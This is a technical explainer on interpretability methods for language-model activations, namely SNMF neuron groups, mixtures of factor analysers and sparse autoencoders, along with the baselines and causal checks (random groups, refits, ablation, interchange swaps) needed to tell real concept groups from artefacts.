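*From Directions to Regions* moves away from the assumption that a concept is a single direction. Its method, mixtures of factor analysers (MFA), treats activations as a collection of clusters, each with its own centre and its own main directions of variation. An activation x in region j has the form

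x = μ_j + W_j u + noise

where μ_j is the centre of the region, the columns of W_j are its main directions and u says how far the activation lies along each of them. Training adjusts all the regions so that the observed activations become as probable as possible. For a new activation, the model calculates how probable it is under each region and usually assigns most of it to one.

For example, one region in Llama covers film genres. Moving activations towards its centre makes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "comedy" more likely. Directions within the region distinguish between fantasy, television series and spy stories. Another region covers uses of the word "National", with separate directions for sports leagues and political bodies.

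Shafran, Ronen and colleagues trained 12 of these mixtures on residual-stream activations, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten directions per region. Each mixture learned from 100 million activations, about 20,000 times as many as in a typical SNMF experiment, assuming an average of 25 tokens per sentence. MFA can use this many because it trains in batches and does not store coefficients for every token.

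Even with thousands of regions, a concept can be spread over several features. In a sample of 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 regions, a language model judged that 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. Emotion, for example, can span a group of neighbouring regions, with separate ones for happiness and surprise.

The causal tests use two tasks from the MIB benchmark. In RAVEL, a method has to find the part of an activation that represents one attribute, such as a city's continent, so that replacing this part changes the model's answer accordingly. In MCQA, it has to find the part that represents the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in per cent. DAS is a supervised method that learns directions specifically for each variable.

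| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
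| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beats the SAEs on all eight variables and PCA on seven, and it scores slightly above DAS on continents. But these results come from new, smaller mixtures. For RAVEL, the researchers trained mixtures with 25 or 50 regions on the benchmark's own training examples, and for MCQA they used 100 or 250 regions. They reported the best combination of settings. The SAEs were large, general-purpose dictionaries, and their scores came from the benchmark's earlier publication. The SNMF experiments also compared a small model fitted to relevant text with a general-purpose dictionary. Both results suggest that fitting a method to the right text may matter as much as the choice of method.

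The regions also contribute less to the RAVEL results than the comparison with SAEs suggests. A single factor analyser, which uses one set of directions for all the data, did as well as the mixture on RAVEL but reached only about 35 per cent on MCQA for both models. Using only the centres of the regions, without the directions within them, reduced MCQA accuracy on Gemma from 80 to 39 per cent but hardly changed the RAVEL scores. Capturing answer position therefore seems to require both the regions and the directions within them.

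The steering experiments did use the large mixtures. Instead of adding a direction, the researchers moved the activations part of the way towards a region's centre:

x → (1 − α)x + αμ

On Gemma, MFA's median score was about twice that of SAE features. On Llama it was about a third higher, though one of the two layers lowered the average. Increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000 brought no consistent gain. The comparison again used random samples of 250 regions and 250 SAE features, which represented different concepts. The DiffMeans directions were for the SAE features' concepts, so they can't show whether MFA's concepts were easier to elicit.

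In another comparison, features judged interpretable made up 96 per cent of an average MFA description, weighted by size, but only 29 per cent of an average SAE description. However, an SAE feature counted only if its existing Neuronpedia label was related to the text, while the criterion was more flexible for the part of an MFA description that concerns variation within a region. That part counted if the activation's nearest neighbours there shared a concept.

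With 32,000 regions, MFA had a lower reconstruction error than the SAE in two of the four layers, although the researchers write that SAEs always had the lower error. One of the two was layer 8 of Llama, where MFA's mean squared error was 0.004 and the SAE's was 0.023.

The MFA paper does not compare MFA with SNMF or mention the earlier method. The two papers use similar steering tests, but they steer at different layers, towards different concepts, and set the steering strength differently, so their scores can't be compared directly. Researchers could easily run a small direct comparison by fitting both methods to the same 200 sentences and steering towards the same concepts. MFA regions in the residual stream also have no weights on neurons, so researchers would still need another method to find out which neurons move an activation into the film region.

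### Which method for which task

Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that SNMF can compete with SAEs in small evaluations, but that large-scale systematic comparisons remain limited. This cautious assessment comes partly from Shafran and Geva, two of the survey's co-authors, who were among those who introduced the method. For now, the choice depends mostly on the task and the amount of text.

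| Task | First choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Find the neurons behind concepts in a few hundred sentences | SNMF | groups describe only that text |
| Explore what a model represents across general text | public SAE | features may split or respond unreliably |
| Detect a concept with a known description | supervised probe | needs labelled examples |
| Make a model write about a known concept | prompt, then ReFT-r1 or DiffMeans | shows little about how the model works |
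| Trace influences between layers | transcoder or neuron circuit | transcoders are approximate, neurons hard to label |
| Study concepts that form clusters or curves | MFA | no link to particular neurons |

These methods can also work together. A researcher could search a public SAE for a feature of interest, collect a few hundred sentences that activate it and unrelated ones that don't, and run SNMF on the neurons of a nearby MLP layer. The SAE would supply a concept that nobody had to think of in advance, and SNMF would supply candidate neurons for it. Taking the sentences from ordinary text would also avoid GPT-4o-mini's stylistic habits.

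## Checks that separate a real group from an artefact

A neuron group can pass the detection and steering tests and still be an accident of the starting values, a by-product of repeated words, or one useful neuron grouped with 142 that add nothing. Each explanation has testable predictions, but Shafran and colleagues tested few of them.

### Whether the group comes back

If a group reflects the model, the algorithm should find it again from different starting values and on new sentences about the same concepts. Groups have no fixed order, so researchers have to match them between runs by the cosine similarity of their columns in Z. Suppose one run finds groups for Saturday and Sunday, and a second run finds groups A and B, with these invented similarities:

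| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sunday | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If we match each day's group to its nearest neighbour in the second run, both match A and both seem to recur. The Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, which pairs Saturday with B and Sunday with A. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, only Sunday then counts as recurring. This is a better description because the second run has only one group that closely resembles either day.

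A similarity of 0.7 is a high threshold for sparse groups. Two groups of 143 equally weighted neurons must share about 100 of them to reach it, whereas two random groups of that size in a Llama layer share one or two.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used this matching on SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

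SNMF with 100 groups should do better than this, because Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with ReLU activations reported that the SAEs shared over 90 per cent of their features. It would be a poor result if only half of the SNMF groups recurred.

Testing stability requires different starting values on each run. The SVD-based start involves no randomness, so it returns the same groups every time on the same table, and repeating it doesn't test stability. Paulo and Belrose similarly point out that all the public Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed, so another study's success in matching features between layers probably depended on that shared seed.

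A group that has no counterpart in most refits cannot support a claim about which neurons encode a concept, though it may still respond to something real. One SAE feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations had a label score of 0.865, but the feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. The second run's features may have captured other patterns. Refitting on new text is a harder test than refitting from new starting values, because a group that recurs only on the original 200 sentences may be specific to them. Shafran and colleagues do not report matching groups between runs or refitting on new text to measure stability.

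### Random groups

A group's score is hard to interpret without knowing what score the same procedure gives when there is no concept to find. The simplest baseline assigns a real group's weights to randomly chosen neurons, which preserves the group's size and norm. The random neurons should have similar average activity to the real ones, since SNMF favours strongly active neurons.

The random groups must then go through the whole procedure. Researchers fix Z at the random groups, fit only the coefficients Y, write labels from the strongest tokens, generate test sentences and keep the best of the 14 steering settings. A group found by the factorisation fails if its scores fall within the range of the random groups' scores. With 100 groups, about five would beat 95 per cent of random groups by chance, so the cut-off must be stricter than 95 per cent.

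Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a comparison of this kind on SAEs. They fixed the decoder, which holds the features' directions, at random values in one baseline, and fixed the encoder, which determines when features are active, in another. A "soft-frozen" version trained the decoder but kept every direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Label accuracy was 0.88 for soft-frozen SAEs and 0.90 for fully trained ones. With a fixed encoder, about 30 per cent of features still had label scores above 0.7.

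The soft-frozen result is less damaging to SAEs than it first appears, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen features could still learn a great deal. In reconstruction, the fully frozen versions explained only 58 to 60 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for a trained SAE. But on a test of whether a single feature could identify a concept, the frozen decoder and the trained SAE both scored 0.70. A large dictionary will contain some useful features by chance. SNMF has far fewer groups, which should reduce this problem, but only a random baseline would show by how much.

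Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Researchers could test SNMF in the same way, by planting groups with known neurons in an artificial table and counting how many SNMF recovers. The planted groups should include rare ones and ones that share neurons, because the method is most likely to fail on these.

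Apart from the random pairings in the test of hierarchies, Shafran and colleagues report no controls of this kind.

### Shuffled activations and random networks

Another baseline shuffles each neuron's activations across tokens, independently of the other neurons. This preserves how often and how strongly each neuron is active but destroys the tendency of neurons to be active together. Suppose two neurons both have activations (3, 3, 0, 0) on four tokens. One group reproduces them exactly. If shuffling changes the second neuron's activations to (3, 0, 3, 0), the best single group leaves a squared error of 9, compared with a total of 36 for the squared activations.

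Groups from the real table should explain much more of the activations than the same number of groups from the shuffled table. A group that closely matches one from the shuffled table probably reflects the neurons' average activity, which shuffling doesn't change. This test is easy to pass, though, because any text that repeats words will repeatedly activate the same neurons together.

A model with random weights is a harder baseline because it still gives the same word the same embedding, so repeated words produce related activations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. At the largest size, a language model given the features' labels could predict where the features were active about as well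 for the random networks as for the trained one. The random networks scored relatively low only at smaller sizes. When the researchers instead gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, the scores fell close to chance.

The features still differed in kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. For an SNMF group, let p_t be the share of its total coefficient that falls on token t. The entropy is

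H = −Σ_t p_t ln p_t

The entropy of a group's activation across tokens is 0 if the group is active on a single token and ln 7 ≈ 1.95 if it is equally active on seven weekday names. Features became less tied to single tokens in deeper layers of the trained models, but not in deeper layers of the random networks.

A random-network control matters most for Llama's first layer, where SNMF had its highest average detection score. A random network might well produce a group like the one for "resonate". Researchers should factorise the same sentences in a randomised Llama and compare detection scores layer by layer. If the scores are similar, the original scores are not evidence of anything the model learned. This comparison does not work for steering, because a random network produces only nonsense. Shafran and colleagues did not run this control or the shuffled one.

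### Natural text and near misses

The examples that activate a group most strongly can suggest a simpler concept than the group represents. If a group is active on 10,000 tokens, someone who reads the top 20 sees only 0.2 per cent of them. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the top sentences for a neuron or direction could suggest one concept in one dataset and a different one in another. They attributed this partly to the narrow range of text in each dataset and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. SNMF takes its labels from only 200 sentences, so they could be wrong in the same way.

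Researchers can check a label by running the model on several kinds of ordinary text and sampling tokens from the whole range of the group's activity. People or a language model can then mark which passages express the concept, without seeing the group's scores. The sample should include near misses, which for "Tuesday" would be the other weekdays and the restaurant chain Ruby Tuesday. It should also include phrases such as "the day after Monday", which express the concept without using the word. A group that stays inactive on these phrases represents the word more than the day.

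A simple measure is the share of pairs in which the group scores higher on a passage about the concept than on a near miss. A group that stays close to 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, needs a broader label. A group that appears to encode unrelated concepts in different corpora should lose its label. The detection test of Shafran and colleagues uses no natural text or near misses.

### Removing the group

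To find out whether the model depends on a group, researchers have to remove the group on text where the concept occurs naturally and see whether the behaviour fails, because steering doesn't show this.

Setting the group's neurons to zero removes too much if other groups use the same neurons. Take the earlier groups (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1, 0), both present in the activations (2, 2, 2, 0). Setting neurons 1 and 3 to zero leaves (0, 2, 0, 0), which damages the second group. It is better to subtract only the first group's contribution:

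a → a − yz

This leaves (0, 2, 1, 0), so the second group is intact. Steering with −f, by contrast, subtracts a chosen amount even at tokens where the group is absent.

For example, removing a weekday group should lower the model's accuracy at completing "The day after Monday is" much more than removing random groups that change the layer's output by the same amount. If it doesn't, the model does not need the group for this task. The group may still represent the concept, because other neurons or later layers can carry the same information. Shafran and colleagues do not report removing any groups.

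Removal and steering also need a test of specificity, which measures how much the intervention affects other concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that steering one feature often affects many concepts, even in idealised settings where the features hardly interact. Features can therefore occupy separate parts of the activation space and still affect many concepts when steered. Likewise, a small overlap in neurons doesn't show that two SNMF groups have separate effects.

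Researchers could measure specificity with the texts they already have. A judge would score each steered text for all 100 group labels, not just the label of the amplified group. If steering towards "programming" raises the scores for "mathematics" and "business" just as much, the group has no specific effect on programming. In the SNMF paper, only the weekday experiment has a table comparing effects across concepts, and it covers only the seven days.

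### Comparing the group with its best neuron

The most direct test of the paper's central claim is whether the group identifies the concept better than its best single neuron does. Two neurons that are each ambiguous can identify a concept together. Suppose neuron 1 has an activation of 1 for "Japan" and "jazz", neuron 2 has an activation of 1 for "Japan" and "volcano", and both are otherwise 0. If the three words are equally common, only half of each neuron's activations are for "Japan". The sum of the two neurons is 2 for "Japan" and 1 for the other two words, so a threshold of 1.5 separates "Japan" from both.

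Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove a general version for the features of a ReLU SAE, which they call neurons. Each neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept only if such a boundary can separate all examples of the concept from everything else. Requiring several neurons to be active at once can pick out more concepts. For example, no single threshold separates the points between −1 and 1 on a line from points at −2 and 2, but two thresholds do. Some concepts can't be picked out this way with any number of neurons, because other data lie among their examples.

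The theorem shows what suitable neurons could represent, not what trained ones do. It also requires all the chosen neurons to be active, whereas an SNMF group adds up its neurons and can score highly when only some are active. Whether a particular group depends on the combination is a question for experiment:

1. On one half of a set of natural texts, find the neuron that best separates the concept from near misses.
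2. On the other half, compare it with the whole group.
3. Repeat the comparison with the 5, 20 and 70 neurons that have the largest weights, and with random subsets of the same sizes.
4. Amplify the single neuron, the subsets and the whole group to the same KL divergence, and compare their effects on the text.

If the best single neuron does as well as the group on both detection and steering, there is no evidence that the neurons encode the concept together. If 20 neurons do as well as all 143, the other 123 are probably there only because the winner-take-all step fixes the size of every group. The evidence that the neurons encode the concept together is strongest when performance keeps rising as neurons are added and no small subset matches the full group.

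Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for SAE features in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They report that sets of features that activate together captured concepts more completely than individual features, while remaining specific. Shafran and colleagues amplified subsets of the weekday groups, but did not compare any group with its best neuron. That comparison is the most important missing experiment, because single neurons in Llama had already done well on a similar detection test.

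### Swapping known variables

The tests so far depend on a label that someone has to interpret. An interchange intervention avoids this by using questions whose correct answers are known in advance. Researchers run the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, then copy one part of the activations from the source run into the base run. If that part represents a particular variable, the base answer should change predictably.

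For a set G of SNMF groups, researchers could estimate the coefficients in both runs and exchange only those in G:

a_base → a_base + Σ_{j∈G} (y_j,source − y_j,base) z_j

Everything else in the base activations stays the same, including whatever the factorisation failed to explain.

The RAVEL benchmark, which Huang, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses swaps of this kind. In an example from Korznikov and colleagues, the base is Paris and the source is Tokyo. If the country is changed successfully, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The "cause" score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the "isolation" score measures how often the others stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

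An intervention that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of about 1, so it scores about 0.5 overall. The frozen decoder, whose directions are random, scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues describe the frozen decoder's score as surprisingly good, but measured from 0.5, it is roughly a third to a half of the trained SAE's improvement. That is still too much to ignore, and the soft-frozen version did at least as well as the trained SAE. The test uses labelled examples to choose which features to swap, and this search can find useful combinations even in a random dictionary. An SNMF evaluation would need to run the same search over random groups.

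MIB, the 2025 benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, also has tasks in which researchers can write down the steps a model might follow. In the multiple-choice task, the model might first find the position of the correct answer and then give the letter at that position. If researchers copy the position from a source prompt where the third option is correct into the model's run on a base prompt, the model should answer with the base prompt's third letter. If it gives the source prompt's letter, they have copied the letter instead. MIB found that SAE features were no better than the ordinary coordinates of the hidden vectors at locating variables such as this position.

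Shafran and colleagues cite both benchmarks as evidence of SAEs' weaknesses but do not test SNMF on either. Their later tests of mixtures of factor analysers show that this was feasible. A low score would not necessarily count against the groups, because attention layers might carry the variable instead.

### Dormant pathways

A swap can also give the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that changing activations along a direction can activate a pathway the model does not normally use. Suppose the activation along a direction u varies with the concept but does not affect the output, while the activation along a perpendicular direction w affects the output but is always zero in ordinary text. The activation along u is −1 in the base run and 1 in the source run. If researchers swap the component along (u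 + w)/√2, the base activation changes by u + w. This raises its value along w from 0 to 1, which changes the answer even though the model never used w for this concept.

The paper reports such cases in two language tasks, one of them factual recall. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covered explanations that most researchers would accept, and that the examples resulted from how the experiments trained and evaluated the directions. The two groups disagreed more about whether to call these directions illusory than about the need for further evidence.

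MLP activations have many directions in which the problem can arise. In Llama, W_V maps 14,336 neurons to 4,096 dimensions, so at least 10,240 independent directions in the neurons' activations have no effect on the layer's output. SNMF should be less vulnerable than methods that search for directions with a large effect on the answer. Before the winner-take-all step, each group is a weighted sum of real activations, so it cannot contain a direction that is always inactive.

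Deleting small weights can reintroduce the problem. Suppose two neurons are always equally active but have opposite output vectors, v and −v, so their contributions cancel. If only the first neuron survives the deletion, the group's direction becomes v, and amplifying it can steer the text even though the pair never does so in normal use. Ablating the first neuron would also wrongly suggest that the pair affects the text, because removing it leaves −v uncancelled and changes the output.

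Researchers can check whether the layer's actual output, W_V a, moves along f when the concept appears in ordinary text. If it doesn't, a strong steering effect is not evidence that the model uses the group. Shafran and colleagues do not report this check. They compare how well DiffMeans and SNMF directions steer the model, but do not report whether the two point the same way.

### A hypothetical group

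Suppose SNMF finds a group of 143 neurons labelled "Japan" in layer 18 of Llama. The group has a detection score of 2.9 and a good steering score. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Check | Result for the group | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New starting values | recurs in 9 of 10 refits | at least 6 required |
| New text | recurs in 7 of 10 refits | at least 6 required |
| Random groups | detection score 2.9 | highest of 500 random groups: 1.8 |
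| Shuffled activations | highest similarity to any group: 0.12 | 0.7 would count as a match |
| Random network | detection score 2.9 | best group there: 3.1 |
| Random network, texts without the word "Japan" | detection score 2.1 | best group there: 0.4 |
| Natural text, unrelated topics | ranks 97% of pairs correctly | guessing: 50% |
| Natural text about South Korea and China | ranks 86% of pairs correctly | best single neuron: 74% |
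| Same near misses, 30 largest weights | ranks 85% of pairs correctly | whole group: 86% |
| Layer's output moves along f | cosine similarity 0.31 | random groups: 0.02 |
| Removal, country of Japanese cities | accuracy falls from 92% to 81% | random groups: 91% |
| Removal, language of Japanese cities | accuracy falls from 89% to 77% | random groups: 88% |
| Swap of country between cities | cause 0.34, isolation 0.69 | no intervention: about 0 and 1 |

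The group recurs and clearly outperforms the random groups, but a random network also contains a group that responds to the word "Japan". The researcher therefore repeats the test with passages that mention Kyoto, the yen or the Shinkansen without naming the country. Only the trained model passes this test, so its group responds to more than the word itself.

The whole group distinguishes Japan from its neighbours better than its best single neuron does, which supports joint encoding. But 30 of its 143 neurons do almost as well as the whole group. The researcher should reduce the group to those 30 and repeat the causal tests on fresh text, because the removal results apply to the original group.

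Removing the group lowers accuracy on questions about countries, but the model still answers most of them correctly, so it does not depend on this group alone. Accuracy on questions about languages falls by about the same amount. The swap changes the country in 34 per cent of cases and disturbs other attributes in 31 per cent, which confirms that the group is not specific to the country. The average score is 0.515, barely above the score for doing nothing.

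The researcher can reasonably say that these neurons respond together to text about Japan and contribute to several kinds of answer about the country. The label "Japan" is acceptable if it means this general association, but it would be wrong to say that the group encodes which country a city is in.
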